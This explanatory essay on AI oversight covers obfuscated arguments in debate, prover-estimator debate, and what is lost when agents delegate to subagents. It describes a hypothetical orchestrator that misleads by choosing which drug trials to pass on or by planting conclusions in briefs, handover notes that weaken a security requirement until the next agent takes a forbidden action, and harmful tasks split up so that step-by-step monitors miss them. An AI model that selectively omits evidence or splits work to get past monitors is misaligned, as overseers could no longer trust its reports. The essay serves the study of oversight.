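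The honest and dishonest debaters both tell the judge that the other's argument must contain a mistake, though they can't say where. Every step the judge might check in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. A judge might well accept that a mistake in a published proof is easier to find than a factor of a huge number, so that failing to find a mistake is good evidence for the proof. The judge had no such clue in their physics problems, and as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. The honest arguments were also long, with around 30 claims before the debaters had written out half of them. By the time the debate reached a small claim, the two sides often disagreed so little that the judge needed to be at least 99% sure to favour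 the honest one.

Other experts weren't systematically asked to look for the flaws, so some may have been easier to find than the debaters thought. But the method for creating such flaws is general. Suppose *F* is false, and *A* is a statement as likely to be true as false. The dishonest debater claims "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second claim is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false, while the second counts as true in formal logic. Exactly one claim is false, and nobody knows which. He can still split the false one in the same way by splitting both. After ten rounds he has 1,024 steps, exactly one of them false.

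An expert's knowledge may not help, because it may not apply to the pieces the opponent has split the argument into. A physicist may know from experience that an answer is wrong but have no sense of which of 1,024 unfamiliar claims contains the error. Wei Dai raised a similar difficulty about translators, who can apply much of their knowledge only to whole sentences.

### How many steps to check

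When neither side can locate the flaw, they can still check steps at random. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 50 different steps gives a 5% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, they would have to check 950.

Now suppose that the conclusion can be false only if at least 200 of the 1,000 steps are wrong. Each check then has at least a 20% chance of finding a false step, and the probability that 50 checks all miss is at most about

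0.8<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.000014,

or one in 70,000. The length of the argument is the same in both cases. What has changed is the number of mistakes needed to overturn its conclusion.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that, unless debaters can reliably find flaws, people can trust only arguments that are short or robust enough for random checks to work. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. If people can check every step, they hardly need a debate. Both sides could write out their full arguments, and a model trained to judge steps the way a human does could read them all.

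*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses another defence, in which Bob gives Alice a related problem that he built so that he knows the answer. In the RSA case, he could multiply two large primes of his own and ask her whether the product has a factor below some number. If she can't tell, she probably had no good reason for her claims about RSA-2048. This approach works for only some kinds of problem, and it doesn't locate the false claim.

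### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, first published in June 2025, changes what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the false subclaim, only to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator. In outline, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proceeds as follows:

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob gives the probability that it is true.
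2. Alice says whether his figure is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The rules compare Bob's first figure with the one that his new probabilities imply. If the figure moved in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the gap and Bob loses the same amount. If it moved the other way, she loses.
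5. Alice chooses the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with higher stakes.
6. When they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge, the person's verdict replaces Bob's new probabilities in the comparison.

Suppose an honest Alice claims that the director sold her shares after the company lost its contract. Bob wrongly gives this a probability of 20%. Alice says the figure is too low and offers two subclaims: that the company lost the contract on 10 March, and that the director sold on 17 March. If Bob gives each 95% and treats them as independent, they imply about 90% for the original claim, and Alice gains from a gap of 70 percentage points. He could avoid this by giving them 40% and 50%, which imply 20%. Alice then picks the first, the judge reads the company's letters and finds it true, and she gains from a gap of 60 points at higher stakes.

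Bob's new role also solves the problem of the 1,024 steps. He knows the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%. When Alice splits it into two subclaims, he gives each 50% and adds that exactly one is true, which still implies 0% for the conclusion. Alice picks one and splits it, and he gives each new part 75%. The next pair get 87.5%, and by the tenth round he gives 99.9%. If the last step is true, he was off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing. In the rare case that it is false, she loses nearly the whole stake. On average she gains nothing from her false argument, although Bob never finds the flaw.

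### When one mistake can overturn everything

If all 1,024 steps are true, a dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities and insist that the conclusion is false. He is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, so the honest Alice gains almost nothing either. The protocol needs to reward honest arguments more than false ones, and it relies on an assumption called stability to do so.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fixed and preferably small. This has to hold however the mistakes are correlated.

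In the earlier example, where 66 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, at least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most about a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the papers share mistakes, so ρ is about 4. In a chain of 20 steps that must all be true, the conclusion could be certain to fail even if each step has only a 5% chance of being wrong. This happens if exactly one step is always wrong but which one varies, and ρ is then 20.

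The theorem guarantees that if Alice is honest, knows the answers to all her subclaims and has a stable way to split the question, she can secure a certain average reward against any Bob, however powerful. If she often gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that holds her average reward below that level. He needs only moderately more computation than Alice, provided she splits each claim into a few parts, because the computation he needs grows roughly eightfold with each extra part. So if Alice learns to maximise her reward while Bob keeps finding good replies, she should end up answering nearly all questions correctly.

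A true argument can lose if it isn't stable, but Bob can still defeat false ones on average. This errs on the side of safety but means rejecting some honest work. Alice needs only one stable argument, so she can look for another if her first is fragile, but some true claims may have no stable argument. Mathematical proofs are an obvious difficulty because a single false step can ruin them. The paper suggests having debaters write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and keeping debate for evidence that people have to weigh.

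The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with an individual wrong answer. They also assume that the judge rules correctly on the small claims. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him by a procedure that needs the right answers, so training might not find him. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the theorem.

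In October 2026, Li and colleagues strengthened the guarantee in the protocol that lets Bob object to fragile arguments. Honesty is now the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question separately. Bob picks subclaims at random, giving more weight to those that matter most to the conclusion, and doesn't have to estimate probabilities.

At each level, Bob's chance of still following a false claim is at least 1/ρ. With 99 papers at every level and two thirds of them in support, he has at least a one in four chance at each level, or one in 1,024 over five levels. Around 3,000 repetitions would catch a false answer 95% of the time, which is many repetitions but far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion claims at the end of the full argument. With five levels of 20-step chains, his chance falls to one in 3.2 million, which is no better than picking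 one of the final claims at random. Li and colleagues proved that no other rules can do substantially better if the only way to learn about the final claims is to ask for human judgements of them. If Bob already knows where the flaw is, he can go straight to it.

Both protocols also need a sound rule for inferring the main claim from the subclaims. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify this rule. If the debaters and the judge accepted a rule that the drug report's three statements prove the drug works, Bob's random checks would find nothing wrong, because each statement is true. The judge would still need to ask whether the statements together support the conclusion.

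### A trial with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train real language models in prover-estimator debate, using questions about long passages. The prover and estimator both started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and further runs used models with 3 and 8 billion. A stronger model judged the final claims. After each round of debates, the estimator was trained to give probabilities that matched the stronger model's verdicts. The prover learned more slowly, from its rewards.

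The training failed. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it was given the passage. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, so even a correct ruling on the last one would have been little evidence about whether the original answer was correct.

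Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through training, and say it doesn't refute the theory. They also list more ordinary causes, including small models, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts. These models were far weaker than the best available in 2026, and they failed at the basic skills the protocol needs before anyone tried to deceive them. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether capable models could use the protocol to defeat obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou propose first training the estimator on selected subclaims that are logically connected to the claims they came from, and testing arguments with hidden flaws only once training is stable.

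## What is lost when AI agents delegate to other agents?

Debate relies on an opponent who has seen all of the work. When AI agents divide a job among themselves, there may be no such agent. The orchestrator writes a brief, a set of instructions for one part of the job, which can leave out context. A subagent reads the brief in a fresh context, does the work and returns a result. The result can also leave out context, and the orchestrator often sees nothing else, so it doesn't know what the subagent read or which of its searches failed.

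One reason to delegate in this way is to keep each context short. An agent working alone must process all its earlier steps every time it acts. Under the formula in *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent that takes 100 equal steps processes 4,950 earlier steps in total. Four subagents taking 25 steps each would process 1,200 in total, plus whatever they pass to each other.

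### Accurate summaries of a one-sided selection

Suppose an orchestrator has to report on whether a drug works, and its search finds 12 trials of equal size. In six of them, 75% of the patients who took the drug improved, compared with 65% of those who took a placebo. In the other six, the figures were reversed. Over all 12 trials, 70% of patients in each group improved, so together the trials give no sign that the drug works.

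The orchestrator sends only the six favourable trials to three subagents, two trials each, with the instruction "Summarise these trials". Each subagent accurately reports that more patients improved on the drug. The orchestrator then writes that all six trials favoured the drug, by ten percentage points, and every figure in its report matches a source.

No subagent could have caught this, because each would have received the same brief and written the same summary if only six trials existed. The proof about identical parts therefore applies. The evidence is in the orchestrator's record, where the search results list 12 trials and the briefs mention six. Comparing the two shows that the orchestrator left out six trials, but not whether it did so to make the report favourable or because it ran out of room.

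### Right answers to the wrong question

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested delegation on jobs that should be easy to split. Each job was a short list of unrelated facts to look up: the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' growth rates or the launch years of products. Some of the facts dated from before the models' knowledge ended and some from after. A single agent could search the web itself. In the delegated versions only the subagents could search, and they were copies of the orchestrator's model. These are the average accuracies over four models and the four kinds of fact:

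| | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that could choose whether to delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator that had to delegate | 77% | 66% |

Delegation did little harm on older facts but lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points on newer ones, partly because orchestrators added details to their briefs that the user hadn't given. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified in its brief what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for new ones. Asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, it told a subagent to find the release year of a song with that name. The subagent correctly answered 2015. An overseer who compared this answer only with the brief would have approved it, because spotting the mistake requires seeing the user's original question.

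Subagents also left out information when they reported back. In one case, an orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which refused access. The subagent didn't mention this, so the orchestrator sent further requests that met the same refusal. On questions where a website blocked a page, single agents answered 73% correctly, compared with 54% for orchestrators that had to delegate. The two groups of questions weren't the same, so delegation may not explain the whole gap.

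Telling subagents to report blocked pages raised GPT-5's accuracy on the newer growth rates from 35% to 44% when it had to delegate, still well below the 89% a single agent scored. With the same instruction, accuracy fell from 73% to 64% for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights.

Orchestrators did not always accept correct results. One subagent correctly reported that a book came out in 2016, but the orchestrator rejected this because it recalled the date as 2022. Orchestrators disagreed outright with only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers. More often, they requested an answer they already had, doing so for 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% about newer ones.

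An orchestrator that can't tell a well-researched answer from a guess can reasonably ask again, but another copy of the same model, given the same brief, may well make the same mistake. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), a test built on a chain of calculations, retrying reproduced the hidden faults. When the brief was ambiguous, agents recovered 30% of the time, by guessing what it meant.

The models that Stojanovska and colleagues tested all date from 2025, and better models may write better briefs. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models built AI agents for businesses, with an orchestrator directing a subagent that wrote the code. The exact names of data fields went missing in about 10% of the builds, but the strongest models didn't have this problem. Greater ability helps an orchestrator that is trying to pass on what matters, but it would also help one that was choosing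 which trials to leave out.

### A requirement that becomes a remark

An agent can pass on every fact about a task without making clear what those facts require the next agent to do. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline. A reviewer notices that the summary needs security approval and doesn't have it. The handover note mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality that shouldn't delay the summary. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and sends the summary anyway.

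Sun and colleagues studied 1,296 such cases, and the reviewer had spotted the problem in all of them. When the note included the full requirement, no agent took the forbidden action. Notes that left the problem for someone else to deal with weakened the requirement in 77% of cases, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 61%. Repeated compression weakened the requirement more often, in 97% of cases, but led to forbidden actions in only 32%.

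These rates don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues designed the experiment to produce weakened notes and told the receiving agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. Repairing the notes gave better evidence that they caused the failures. When two models each acted on 64 notes, most of them damaged, they took the forbidden action 85% of the time. After the researchers restored the full requirement to the notes, the models never took that action.

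Telling the models to check for authorisation worked almost as well, cutting forbidden actions to 1.6%, but about 95% of the notes were still damaged. An overseer who watched only the final actions would have thought the handovers were working. One who checked the facts in the supplier note would also have missed the problem, because the note does record that approval is missing. The overseer would have had to compare the note with the reviewer's original finding to notice it.

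### Where to cut a task

Some tasks lose much less than others when agents split them. Yuan and colleagues represent a task as a network of steps, with an arrow from each step to any later step that depends on it. Step *t* depends on step *i* if forgetting *i* would make the agent's action at *t* noticeably worse:

*Q*<sub>t</sub>(without *i*) < *Q*<sub>t</sub>(with *i*) − δ,

where *Q*<sub>t</sub> is how well the agent can expect to do after that action and δ is a small fixed amount. A bridge edge is an arrow whose removal would split the network into two unconnected pieces. Yuan and colleagues argue that agents should delegate only at bridges, because a single link is all that the pieces share.

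In the case of the director who sold her shares, one subagent could look up the sale in the trading records while another looked up the lost contract in the company's letters, and the orchestrator could then compare the dates. This is a good way to split the task because the comparison needs only the date from each search. But the subagents still have to report both dates to the orchestrator.

Yuan and colleagues built a system that looks for bridges as it works and compared it with a single agent and with three other ways of splitting. These are the scores out of 100 with GPT-5.6 Luna:

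| | Single agent | Three other ways of splitting | Splitting at predicted bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing whole programs | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

Splitting the work hurt performance on the two kinds of coding task and usually helped on the others. Yuan and colleagues later examined the runs and found fewer bridges in the coding tasks, where each step tends to depend on many earlier ones. The everyday tasks averaged 2.8 bridges. Allowing more agents than a task's structure could use lowered performance. With a DeepSeek model, the score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 with up to four agents to 64.0 with up to six.

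The true bridges become clear only once a task is finished, so an agent has to guess where they will be. On the everyday tasks, the system's guesses had an F1 of 0.66 with the DeepSeek model. False bridges seemed to do more damage than missed ones, partly because a subagent could wait for information that never came.

Splitting a task in a way that makes it easy to do can make it harder to check. Yuan and colleagues define dependence by what an agent needs to act well. Paying one invoice doesn't depend on having paid another, so forty payments to the same supplier are easy to divide among forty subagents. But an overseer needs to see the payments together to notice that each falls just below the limit for a second signature. Similarly, in the drug example, each subagent can summarise its trials well without knowing about the others.

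### When an agent does better with less

Some systems try to prevent information loss in handovers by copying the orchestrator's whole context to each subagent. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, found that this can make a subagent perform worse than one that starts with only the raw evidence, which lends some support to the case for small inputs.

In one example, a subagent has to find the largest category in a list of spending. Groceries total $70 ($40 and $30) and dining totals $115 ($50, $25 and $40), so dining is larger. But the orchestrator wrote "Groceries is highest" before the later dining bills arrived, and that note is still in the context. The subagent always has the full list, so it can work out the answer itself.

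Hu and Ramachandran tested small Qwen3 models on two kinds of task like this. Some subagents received only the evidence, some also received a correct note, and some received the correct note and up to 32 copies of the outdated one. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the evidence alone.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy with evidence only | Change with a correct note | Change with a correct note and 32 outdated copies |
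|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | +29 | 0 |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | +31 | −19 |
| 4 billion | 82% | +18 | +15 |
| 8 billion | 85% | +15 | +13 |

Only the 1.7-billion-parameter model did clearly worse than if it had started fresh. The outdated notes also misled the smallest model, but the correct note helped it about as much as they hurt it. The two larger models nearly always ignored the outdated notes.

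The models could avoid following outdated conclusions because they had a correct note to compare them with. When Hu and Ramachandran removed that note, every model followed the outdated conclusion most of the time, and the largest model's accuracy fell from 84% to 6%. The evidence was still there, and the model could usually work out the answer when nobody suggested a wrong one. This is worrying for oversight because an orchestrator that wanted a false result might be able to get it by putting the conclusion in the brief, even if it also passed on all the evidence.

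Few real systems would repeat an outdated note 32 times, and the models were tiny by 2026 standards. The harm disappeared when the outdated notes came at the start of the context instead of the end. On two sets of questions based on real text, no model did significantly worse than it would have by starting fresh. The experiment shows that inherited context can do harm, but gives little idea of how often it does.

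Passing on a selection worked best. Subagents given the evidence and the correct note beat those also given the 32 outdated copies by an average of 21 percentage points in the main test, and by 10 and 7 points on the two sets of real questions. But the researchers chose what to pass on, and they knew which note was correct. An orchestrator often won't know, and a dishonest one would choose the notes that suited it, as in the example of the 12 trials.

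### Harm spread over several agents

Some people split tasks on purpose to keep others from noticing harm. Criminals have also split risky tasks to avoid refusals by AI models, according to *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 report from Talos, Cisco's security research group. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) showed that monitors of single steps can miss harm that appears only in combination, and that a wider view isn't always enough to reveal it. In one setting in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), a detector that followed the whole run flagged 99.5% of successful attacks, but a detector that saw only the current step caught just as many. In a test of Factor(U,T), a setup where an untrusted model plans the work, monitors that read only the planner's instructions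 did barely better than guessing.

### Putting the records back together

If the system keeps records of every part, overseers can later piece some of the split task back together, but the full records may be far too long for anyone to read. Anthropic faced this problem after it released a feature in October 2024 that lets its Claude models operate a computer. A single click on a website button looks the same whether the request came from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

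Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described Anthropic's solution in February 2025. It has three stages:

1. A model summarises each interaction separately, recording what the user seemed to want and what happened as a result.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. It rates the possible harm and cites representative interactions.
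3. Human reviewers read the report. If it suggests misuse, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The second stage is possible because the summaries are short. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), while its summary can be a few hundred. If a user has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, the full text comes to 30 million tokens, but summaries of 300 tokens each come to 90,000, which one model can read at once.

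A classifier that scores each interaction for harm also shortens the records, and adding up the scores can expose many weak signs. But a written summary can record that all the clicks were on advertisements, which a low score for each click doesn't. The model was also told to report obvious harm that wasn't on its list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't precisely cover.

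Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The summaries came from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models would probably do better. Sumers and colleagues found the second-stage reports highly reliable but gave no figures. Their reviewers went back to the original interactions only when a report suggested misuse, so they could catch false alarms but would rarely find a pattern the reports had missed.

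A summary can also leave out the detail that connects it to the other summaries, as the notes in the relay of agents did. Anthropic's method reduces this risk by using only two layers of summaries and citing the original interactions, so reviewers can recover missing details if something prompts them to look.

Someone also has to decide which records belong together. Grouping them by user exposes a click farm run from one account, but it could miss one that used a hundred accounts. Another Anthropic system, Clio, looks for patterns across many users, though in less depth. With AI agents, the natural group is everything that the orchestrator and its subagents did for one task. In the drug example, a model that summarised the three subagents' records separately would describe three accurate pieces of work. If it also had the orchestrator's searches and briefs, it could report that the search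 found 12 trials and that six never reached a subagent.
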